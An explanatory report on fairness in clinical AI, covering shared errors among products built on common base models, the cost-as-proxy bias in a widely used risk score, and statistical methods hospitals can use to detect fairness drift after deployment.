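Mixing model families seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the activations, the share instead rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model can reduce shared errors more than a less similar one, because the rate of shared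 errors depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of that correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

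The clearest evidence on shared base models comes from imaging. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small components on frozen image models to outline structures such as polyps and brain tumours, and checked whether the components did well or badly on the same cases. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.96 across five tasks for pairs built on the same base model or on two closely related ones, and 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs. Most of the closely matched pairs differed only in their random starting point, so products that two vendors trained on their own data would probably agree less.

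Choi and colleagues also estimated how many independent models a group of $M$ models is worth, given the average correlation $\rho$ between their failures:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Four different base models were equivalent to 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones, and fine-tuning didn't reliably raise that number. On one task, outlining part of the optic nerve in photographs of the retina, fine-tuning raised the correlation between different base models from 0.31 to about 0.6 and lowered the equivalent number of independent models from 2.4 to about 1.7. This is probably because all the models had now learned from the same local images. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken what a product inherits from its base model but introduce new failures that it shares with competing products. The study didn't compare patient groups, so it doesn't show which patients' scans the models get wrong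 together.

A clinician is usually a more independent check than another model, but not a fully independent one. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that they may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. It recommends measuring how much the errors of doctors and models overlap on the same cases. A hospital can also compare two products this way, by running both on patients whose diagnosis it knows and counting how many diagnoses both miss in each patient group.

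### The risk score that used cost in place of need

The best-known case of a bias reaching many hospitals at once involved a shared platform rather than a foundation model. The platform was a commercial risk score that health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied it at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

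The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who decided whether they would benefit. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

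The algorithm was biased because its developers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. So by predicting costs accurately, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it didn't use race as an input.

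The score was well calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A vendor that checked the score only against the costs it was built to predict would have found almost nothing wrong.

Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the bias because the hospital gave them the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results, and because they knew what the algorithm had been trained to predict. This let them compare patients' scores with both their costs and their health.

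Their most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of automatically selected patients, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. No real algorithm could achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm has to predict. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

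Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

The researchers reported their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost. At equal scores, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This was an experiment on the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show how many customers later received a corrected score.

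A hospital might have gained nothing by changing vendors. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Competing products can share a bias without sharing code if their developers all choose the same convenient prediction target, such as cost.

### When the base model changes

When the developer of a shared base model replaces a version, every product built on that version can change at once, even if the vendors change nothing. In the emergency cases described earlier, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups far more often than GPT-4o did. A vendor that moved a triage product from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without further safeguards could have passed that shift on to every customer in a single day.

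The US Food and Drug Administration accepts plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to its device. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that this approach suits limited, foreseeable changes better than unexpected shifts in behaviour after a foundation model is revised. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't document a case in which such a revision harmed patients, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

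A change to a shared model is hard to detect by comparing hospitals, because it affects all their figures at once. Comparing each hospital with its own past works better. If a gap between patient groups widens at many hospitals in the same week, an upstream change is a more likely cause than separate local changes. A single hospital can't see that pattern, so it needs to know when the model changed in order to rerun its own tests.

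### One audit for many hospitals

Sharing a model also has advantages for fairness. If 200 hospitals each use a different model, all 200 models need to be audited and repaired, and small hospitals may never manage it. With a shared product, a good audit can inform every user and a repair can reach them all. The risk score's bias affected patients across the country, but a study at a single hospital was enough to reveal the cause, and the manufacturer could test a remedy on millions of patients.

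Pooled data can also reveal gaps that no single hospital could establish. Suppose a product detects 90% of disease in group A and 80% in group B, and a hospital has 400 patients with the disease in group A and 40 in group B. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 0.065$$

If one hospital finds a 10-point gap with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 23 points, it can't rule out chance as the cause. If 20 such hospitals combine their results, the interval narrows to between 7 and 13 points.

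When hospitals pool their data, differences in their mix of patients can produce a gap that no single hospital has, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' pooled X-rays. Calculating the gap at each hospital and then averaging the results is safer. The individual results should stay visible, since an average can hide a serious gap at a few sites.

Some of the infrastructure already exists in Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry that gathers results from imaging products at participating sites. To find inherited bias, a registry would need to record patients' demographic groups, the product's version and cut-off, and the base model it was built on. Without the base model, the registry could show that several products perform poorly for the same patient groups, but not that those products share a base model.

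## How can a hospital monitor a product for fairness gaps over time?

A fairness test before launch covers one version of a product and patients from one period. After launch, the patients, clinical practice and the base model can all change, which can change the gaps between patient groups. Researchers call this fairness drift. To detect it, a hospital needs to write a monitoring plan before it sees any results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to write such plans, using examples from Stanford Health Care. A plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and what they should do.

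### The harm, the measure and the groups

The plan starts with what happens to a patient when the product is wrong. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examines this for three kinds of risk score. If a readmission score misses a patient, that patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm only wastes resources. The hospital should therefore monitor the share of cases the score misses. The same applies to a sepsis warning, but at a fixed alarm rate, because any warning system can miss fewer cases by raising more alarms. False alarms can also do harm when a score predicts death in hospital, since doctors may start end-of-life conversations with the family of a patient who would have survived.

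A model can have equal error rates across patient groups without benefiting them equally. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement therefore distinguishes a model's statistical performance from its effect on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, and asks whether gaps between groups have narrowed since the tool was introduced.

Tests of the base model can suggest which groups to watch. Patients under 40 are an obvious group to watch for an imaging product, as are patients with strong accents or long pauses in their speech for a scribe. Roy and colleagues audit 15 characteristics, including insurance, income and housing. A long list covers more kinds of unfairness but also produces more false alarms, so a hospital does better to choose a few groups and one main measure in advance.

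### A baseline and a tolerated gap

The baseline should come from the hospital's own patients. A hospital can get one by running a silent trial, in which the product runs on live data but clinicians don't see the output. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 75 such trials, which found that products often performed worse than they had in earlier tests on stored data. A local test can also reveal gaps between groups. When Byrd (2023) tested a vendor's deterioration score, measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

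A baseline alone won't protect patients from inherited bias, because that bias is there on the first day. If sensitivity is 10 points lower for one group at launch and stays 10 points lower, nothing has drifted. The hospital therefore has to decide how large a gap it will accept, as well as how much change. Alluhaibi proposes a formula for the excess over a tolerated gap $\varepsilon$:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

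A gap $\Delta$ of 10 points with a tolerance of 5 gives an excess of 1. Alluhaibi's scheme, which nobody has yet tested as a whole, triggers a review when the average excess across all monitored characteristics rises more than a set amount above its level in a reference period after launch. A constant gap of 10 points would never trigger a review, so a hospital that uses this rule should add a second one for gaps that are too large from the start.

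*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests the gap in existing care as one guide to how large a gap to tolerate. If clinicians without the product already miss 5% more cases in one group, the hospital might accept a gap of that size for now. Converting the gap into a number of patients also helps. In a group with 50 cases a quarter, a 10-percentage-point gap in the share of cases missed means about 20 additional missed cases a year.

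### How long does it take to detect a gap?

Suppose a hospital runs a product on 10,000 patients a quarter, 10% of them in the smaller group, and 5% of patients in each group have the disease. That gives 50 cases a quarter in the smaller group and 450 in the larger. If the product detects 70% of cases in the smaller group and 80% in the larger, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.21/50 + 0.16/450}$, or about 6.7 percentage points, calculated in the same way as for the hospitals that pool their results. The hospital therefore has only about a 32% chance of finding a statistically significant gap in any one quarter.

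Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of patients needed:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\dfrac{\sigma_1^2}{p} + \dfrac{\sigma_2^2}{1-p}\right)}{(\tau - U)^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{s(1-s)}{\pi}$$

Here $p$ is the smaller group's share of patients, $\tau$ is the true gap and $U$ is the tolerated gap. For each group, $s$ is the sensitivity and $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). With $U = 0$, the hospital needs about 35,800 patients, including about 180 cases in the smaller group. At 50 such cases a quarter, collecting them takes nearly eleven months.

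Other goals take longer, as the same formula shows:

| What the hospital wants to show | Cases needed in the smaller group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point gap is above zero | 180 | 11 months |
| The same, as one of 20 comparisons | 340 | 20 months |
| A 5-point gap (75% against 80%) is above zero | 645 | 3.2 years |
| A 10-point gap is above a tolerance of 5 | 715 | 3.6 years |

The smaller group accounts for 92% of the variance in the example, so more data on the larger group would hardly help. Where staff have to read records to establish outcomes, the hospital can save work by reviewing only some of the larger group's cases. After a year, it has 200 cases in the smaller group and 1,800 in the larger. If it reviews all 200, it needs to review only about 715 of the 1,800 to reach 80% power.

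A hospital should base the interval between reviews on these numbers, not on its committee's meeting schedule. In this hospital, a quarterly report could use data from the latest quarter to detect large, sudden changes and data from the last twelve months to measure the gap itself. It should leave out patients whose outcome isn't known yet, such as those discharged in the past 30 days when the outcome is 30-day readmission. The hospital should also run an additional test whenever there is a new version of the product or its base model.

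### Confidence intervals

The simplest alarm rule compares the confidence interval with the tolerated gap:

$$\Delta \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

If the whole interval lies above the tolerance, the hospital raises an alarm. If the whole interval lies below it, the gap is acceptable for now. If the interval includes the tolerance, the hospital should report the result as inconclusive.

Hospitals and researchers often mistake that last result for good news. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model's sensitivity was 0.83 for White patients and 0.57 for Black patients (p = 0.07), and the study concluded that it "exhibited fairness" across groups. But the published intervals imply a gap of anywhere between about 0 and 52 percentage points. A range that wide gives no reassurance and is a reason to collect more data urgently.

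Singh and colleagues suggest that an organisation auditing its own product could reverse the burden of proof by assuming the gap is too large until the data show otherwise. Having too little data to tell would then count against the product.

Roy and colleagues show that sample size strongly affects which gaps an audit finds. They simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks with known gaps across 15 characteristics. Characteristics with larger gaps reached statistical significance more often (correlation 0.56), but the correlation was stronger (0.78) when gap size was measured relative to the smallest gap the test could detect. A hospital that reports "no significant difference" should also state the smallest gap its test could detect.

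### Control charts

A test of a single quarter's data leaves out earlier quarters. Control charts were developed to address this problem in manufacturing, and hospitals have used them for years to monitor the quality of care. For example, *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) uses them to track low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends the same charts for AI, and *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a model that predicts blood culture results.

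A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind, plots each result against fixed limits, often three standard errors from normal. In the example that would be about 20 points, so the chart would catch a sudden collapse but rarely a lasting 10-point gap. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations. For each quarter $t$, with observed gap $g_t$ and reference gap $g_0$,

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{g_t - g_0}{SE_t} - k\right)$$

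and the hospital raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the change the hospital wants to detect, in standard errors. A 10-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors here, so $k$ is 0.75. With a reference gap of zero and $h = 2$, three quarters might look like this:

| Quarter | Observed gap | Gap in standard errors | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points | 1.32 | 0.57 |
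| 2 | 13 points | 1.91 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 8 points | 1.18 | 2.16 |

No single quarter's result is statistically significant, but the chart raises an alarm in the third quarter. By a standard approximation, this chart takes a little over three quarters on average to detect a 10-point gap and raises a false alarm about once in 24 years. Testing each quarter separately takes about as long to detect the gap, but raises a false alarm in the same direction about once in ten years.

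An exponentially weighted moving average is a simpler alternative. If each new quarter counts for 20% of the average and the previous average for 80%, the standard error eventually falls to a third of a single quarter's, or 2.3 points in the example. However, the average takes several quarters to reflect a sudden change.

A chart can also keep a running total that updates after every patient. Sibanda and Sibanda designed theirs to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a bad outcome. If a product normally misses 20% of cases in a group, a 50% rise in the odds of a miss would mean missing 27%. Each missed case adds $\ln(0.273/0.2) \approx 0.31$ to the total, and each detected case subtracts about 0.10. The chart tracks one group's care rather than the gap between groups, which is useful because the gap can also widen when the other group's care improves.

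The hospital needs to tune the limit $h$ locally. A hospital's volume and its usual failure rate affect how a chart behaves, and Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) set each chart to a chosen probability of false alarm in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on the random cohort of patients than on the disease. A limit tuned on one cohort didn't carry over to another, so a vendor's default may not suit the hospital. The hospital can test a limit on its own past data by shuffling the group labels among patients with the same outcome, since any alarm on the shuffled data is false.

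### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary test's 5% risk of a false alarm applies only to a single look at the data. If a hospital tests new data every quarter for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The risk also rises above 5% if each test uses all the data collected so far. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors whose results are reliable at any single moment from those whose results are reliable over the whole period. A hospital buying a dashboard should ask which kind it is getting.

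Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test of the second kind, based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the product is unfair. To apply it to sensitivity, the hospital pairs each new case from the smaller group with one from the larger. Let $Y$ be 1 if the product detected the case and 0 if it missed it. The gambler starts with $K_0 = 1$, and after each pair the wealth becomes

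$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t^{\text{larger}} - Y_t^{\text{smaller}})\right)$$

The gambler has to choose the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.25, the gambler's wealth grows by 25% when the product detects only the case from the larger group, shrinks by 25% when it detects only the other case, and otherwise stays the same.

If the product is equally sensitive in both groups, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. It can check the wealth after every pair and stop at any time, because the 5% limit covers all the checks combined. The method also works if the hospital tolerates a gap above zero.

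This freedom makes detection somewhat slower. With sensitivities of 70% and 80%, the best stake is about 0.26, and wealth then takes about 225 pairs on average to reach 20. That is more than 13 months in the example, and longer in practice because the gambler has to learn the best stake from the data. A single test at a planned date needs 180 cases for 80% power. A much larger gap, however, would set off the sequential test before the planned test's date. Chugg and colleagues tried their method on credit, census and insurance data, but not in a hospital.

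Some vendors provide only the yes-or-no decision, while others provide the underlying score. A score contains more information and can speed up a test, but the decisions are what matter for patients, and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) cautions that tests on scores are only stand-ins for a test of the decisions.

### Detectors that follow calibration

For a product that gives risks, a detector can watch whether those risks still match what happens. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used one that keeps a running calibration curve:

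$$\operatorname{logit} q = a + b \operatorname{logit} p$$

The model predicts a risk $p$, which the detector corrects to $q$ using recent patients' outcomes. The correction has an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$, which are 0 and 1 if the model is well calibrated. After each outcome, the detector moves $a$ and $b$ slightly towards values that would have predicted that outcome better. The distance between $p$ and $q$ is the estimated calibration error.

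A second algorithm, Adwin (short for adaptive windowing), keeps a window of recent errors and compares the older ones with the newer ones. If errors have grown by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older data. Data from the remaining patients is then used to correct the model. Davis and colleagues made the test one-sided so that improvements don't set it off.

They ran this detector on the whole population. To monitor fairness, a hospital would need a separate curve for each group, and small groups again limit what the detector can find. Calibration uses data from all patients, not just the sick ones, but the number of outcomes still determines how precisely it can be measured. If a well-calibrated model predicts 50 events in the smaller group, the observed number could range from about 37 to 63 by chance alone.

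### Many comparisons and small groups

A hospital that makes five group comparisons on four measures each quarter runs 20 tests a quarter, or 80 a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, even a perfectly fair product would set off about four a year, and staff who investigate those may well ignore the next real alarm.

The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed a risk of 0.25%, and the number of cases needed nearly doubles, as the table above shows. Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This suits a screening report because staff will check its findings again.

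*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) ran a sequential test for each group in parallel, using reports of harm as they arrived, and found that the Bonferroni correction delayed alarms only modestly. In the betting test, monitoring ten groups would raise the limit from 20 to 200, which takes about 77% longer to reach. That is a substantial delay for a hospital with 50 cases a quarter, but going from ten groups to a hundred would lengthen the wait by less than half.

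Small groups also produce extreme results by chance, and combinations such as older Black women soon become very small. Shrinkage steadies their estimates by borrowing information from the other groups. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\tilde{s}_g = w_g\,\hat{s}_g + (1 - w_g)\,\bar{s}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_g}$$

where $\hat{s}_g$ is the group's own sensitivity, $\bar{s}$ the average over all groups, $\tau^2$ the true variance between groups in this formula, and $v_g$ the variance due to chance. Suppose the average is 80%, true sensitivities typically differ from it by 5 points, and the product detected 11 of 20 cases in one group, or 55%. Chance variation with 20 cases is about 9 points, so the group's own result gets a weight of only 0.24 and the estimate becomes 74%. If the product had detected 110 of 200 cases, the weight would be 0.76 and the estimate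 61%.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) develops this idea by modelling how characteristics such as age and sex combine. This approach was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. But because shrinkage assumes that a small group probably resembles the others, a group the product fails will look better served than it is until enough cases accumulate. The hospital should therefore show the raw counts next to the adjusted estimate.

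### After an alarm

An alarm means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not identify the cause. Staff should first rule out faults in the data, such as a laboratory feed that stopped or a clinic that began recording a diagnosis differently. They can then check whether the vendor changed the product or its base model, and whether one site or scanner accounts for the gap. Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram. They sort the possible causes into changes in how common the outcome is, in the inputs, and in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for changed data and changed performance, which a hospital could run for each patient group.

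The plan should specify who receives the alarm and what they may do without further approval, up to switching the product off. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, and which its hospital temporarily disabled. A less drastic step would be to have clinicians recheck the patients in the affected group whom the product has cleared.

Lasting repairs also need testing, because a standard technical fix can leave a gap as it was or even widen it. In Roy and colleagues' simulations of synthetic patients, a separate cut-off for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the scores for each group reduced it in only 19, although that method produced better-calibrated risks. However, Alluhaibi warns that cut-offs based on a protected characteristic may raise legal and ethical problems.

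### Ten years of fairness drift in surgery

Davis and colleagues found the same problem in real patients. They studied 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They used the 2013 cases to train random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race as an input.

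In one study, researchers left one copy of each model unchanged and corrected a second copy whenever a detector found that calibration had worsened in the population as a whole. This led to two updates for the mortality model, six for the readmission model and four for the pneumonia model. Each quarter from 2014 to 2023, the researchers compared women with men and Black patients with White patients.

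| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy, by sex | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy, by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, by sex | Widened | No clear effect of updates |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, by race | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia, calibration, by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than without updates in later years |
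| Readmission, accuracy, by race | Stable | Stable |

The gap between groups can be misleading on its own, as the case of the pneumonia model shows. Without updates, the model's calibration stayed the same for women and got worse for men, so the gap narrowed. Updates helped men more than women, which brought the gap back. Judged by the gap alone, the model without updates was fairer, although its risk estimates were less reliable for men and no better for women.

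The measures also gave conflicting results for the same model. As the gap in calibration between men and women narrowed, the gap in accuracy widened. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so it mostly reflects how often the model correctly identified patients who stayed well. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for women, even though it missed a larger share of pneumonia cases in women than in men.

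Even this dataset was too small for some questions. Women accounted for only 9% of cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the initial sex gap in the mortality model's sensitivity ran from −23 to 22 points. Davis and colleagues couldn't follow racial groups other than Black and White patients. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. They describe the study as exploratory.

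Random forests are not foundation models, so the study's findings apply only by analogy to products built on foundation models. The analogy is strong for drift. The unchanged models drifted because patients and care changed, and a frozen base model is exposed to the same changes. The analogy is weaker for updates, because the study's updates only adjusted the final risk estimates, whereas a new base model can change every feature a product relies on at once. A new base model could therefore have a larger effect on fairness gaps.

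### What running programmes have reported

Many reviews recommend this kind of monitoring, but few hospitals have published results from it. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews and found that standards for fairness surveillance, alarm thresholds and corrective action were weak. The clearest figures come from a 2024 review they cite, by Andersen and colleagues. Of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI, nine described methods that someone had tested or used in a clinic. Three covered fairness, and only one of those described a method in clinical use. Alluhaibi's later review found post-deployment or temporal fairness monitoring in 7 of 87 publications. Hospitals may monitor products without publishing the results, so these figures don't measure how common the practice is.

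Vanderbilt built a dashboard called VAMOS that tracks accuracy, fairness and drift in real time. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham are among the health systems joining a network around it. Stanford's framework is also in use, though Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with fewer resources.

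Most published results on patient groups come from one-off evaluations. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a mortality model on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals and found that performance varied with age but not with sex. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, by Lee, Cato and colleagues, compared usage and deaths across patient groups in a randomised trial at four US hospitals. The system predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. Clinicians opened its detailed screen about equally often for all groups of patients. The risk of dying in hospital was 36% lower with the system overall, and 58% lower among patients whose first language wasn't English. Because the trial had a comparison group, these results are better evidence of who benefits than any error rate, but they cover only the trial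 period.

Another early warning system, CHARTwatch, shows that monitoring only a model's errors can miss changes in care. In its first year and a half on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital, its sensitivity was similar across the groups examined, though it raised more false alarms among the oldest patients. Over the same period, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share among other patients didn't change significantly. Clinicians may have begun to hold conversations that homeless patients had previously been denied, or they may have raised the subject too readily. Only a review of the individual cases could show which, and monitoring sensitivity alone would not have prompted that review.

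## What can be measured when outcomes or demographic data are missing?

The monitoring methods above require data on each patient's outcome and demographic group, which hospitals often don't have. Most gaps in the data have a partial remedy, but the remedies depend on assumptions that can be wrong for the same patients the hospital is worried about.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

When an outcome takes weeks to appear, a hospital can track an earlier one. For example, Feng and colleagues suggest that a hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. A fall in accuracy would be an early warning. The 30-day check is still necessary, because a group that does worse mainly after discharge would look fine at five days.

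Other outcomes are never recorded. A hospital learns that a patient had a blood infection only if a clinician ordered a blood culture. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It affects every measure that depends on knowing who was sick, including sensitivity. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that using data from tested patients to determine gaps between groups in these measures requires further assumptions.

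The most dependable remedy for missing outcomes is to review a random sample of the patients the product didn't flag. Suppose a product flags 500 of 10,000 chest X-rays, and 300 of the flagged patients have the disease. Radiologists then reread one in 20 of the other 9,500 X-rays and find five more cases. That suggests about 100 missed cases in all, and a sensitivity of 300/400, or 75%. Because the estimate of missed cases is based on only five, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 56% to 90%. To compare groups, the hospital would have to review many more X-rays, especially from the smaller group. Researchers often don't follow up unflagged patients either. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven of 13 studies looked up patients with negative screens in a cancer registry.

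*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests reviewing the cases the model is least certain about. This finds errors sooner but misses confident mistakes, so part of the sample should stay random. Whether cases are chosen by uncertainty or at random, review works best when the evidence still exists, as it does with an image, because old records won't reveal an infection that nobody tested for.

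Weighting lets tested patients stand in for similar untested ones. If clinicians test one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts four times:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i}{\pi(X_i)}\,L_i$$

Here $D_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the test and 0 otherwise, $\pi(X_i)$ is the probability of a test given the patient's recorded features, and $L_i$ is the model's error. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a more robust version that also adjusts for differences between hospitals' patients. They applied it to four laboratory results in intensive care. For a marker of heart failure, the uncorrected error was substantially lower than their estimate at two of three hospitals. The true error is unknown because untested patients have no results.

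In simulations where the truth was known, the proposed method was the least biased at hospitals whose patients differed from those in the original data. But every method tried became more biased as an unrecorded factor had a stronger effect on both testing and the outcome. Such factors are common in medicine. For example, a clinician may order a test because the patient looks ill, which the record may not mention, and may notice this more readily in some groups than in others. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of patient whom clinicians never test.

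### Alerts that prevent the outcome

When an alert prompts clinicians to prevent the event it predicted, the data can make the alert look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians give fluids, the pressure doesn't fall, and the warning counts as a false alarm.

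If clinicians respond better to alerts for one group, this effect also distorts the fairness gap. In an invented example, the product detects 80% of impending deteriorations in both groups, but treatment after an alert prevents half of the detected deteriorations in group A and a tenth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate without an alert | 200 | 200 |
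| Of these, patients with an alert | 160 | 160 |
| Deteriorations prevented | 80 | 16 |
| Observed deteriorations after an alert | 80 | 144 |
| Observed deteriorations without an alert | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80/120 = 67% | 144/184 = 78% |

The product appears to work worse for group A, even though group A benefited far more from it. The hospital's real problem is the response to alerts about patients in group B.

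Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct for this by adding the prevented cases back. In terms of the table,

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{deteriorations without an alert}}{\text{observed deteriorations} + \text{prevented deteriorations}}$$

which gives $1 - 40/200$, or 80%, in both groups. In their simulations, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the positive predictive value by about 65%, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth. In practice, though, nobody can count prevented cases. The hospital has to estimate them from the effect of the treatment, separately for each group, and assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. The method also covers only products that make a single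 prediction per patient, which excludes a warning score that updates every hour.

Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would avoid these assumptions, but once clinicians rely on a product, patients without alerts may get worse care. Randomisation also doesn't always help much. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a readmission model whose high-risk patients tended to get a follow-up appointment. Assigning appointments partly at random sped up detection when the model deteriorated for patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the model deteriorated for those without. Among the methods that allowed for the effect of treatment, the most powerful looked for groups whose predicted risks were too extreme, and it worked about as well without randomisation.

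A silent trial also prevents the product from changing the outcome, because clinicians don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that one product in the UK's National Health Service started this way. But silent trials don't solve the problem of untested patients. Most of the 75 trials in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reported accuracy measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against a clinical ground truth on site. A hospital can also run a new version silently alongside the old one, although the old version's alerts will still affect what happens to patients.

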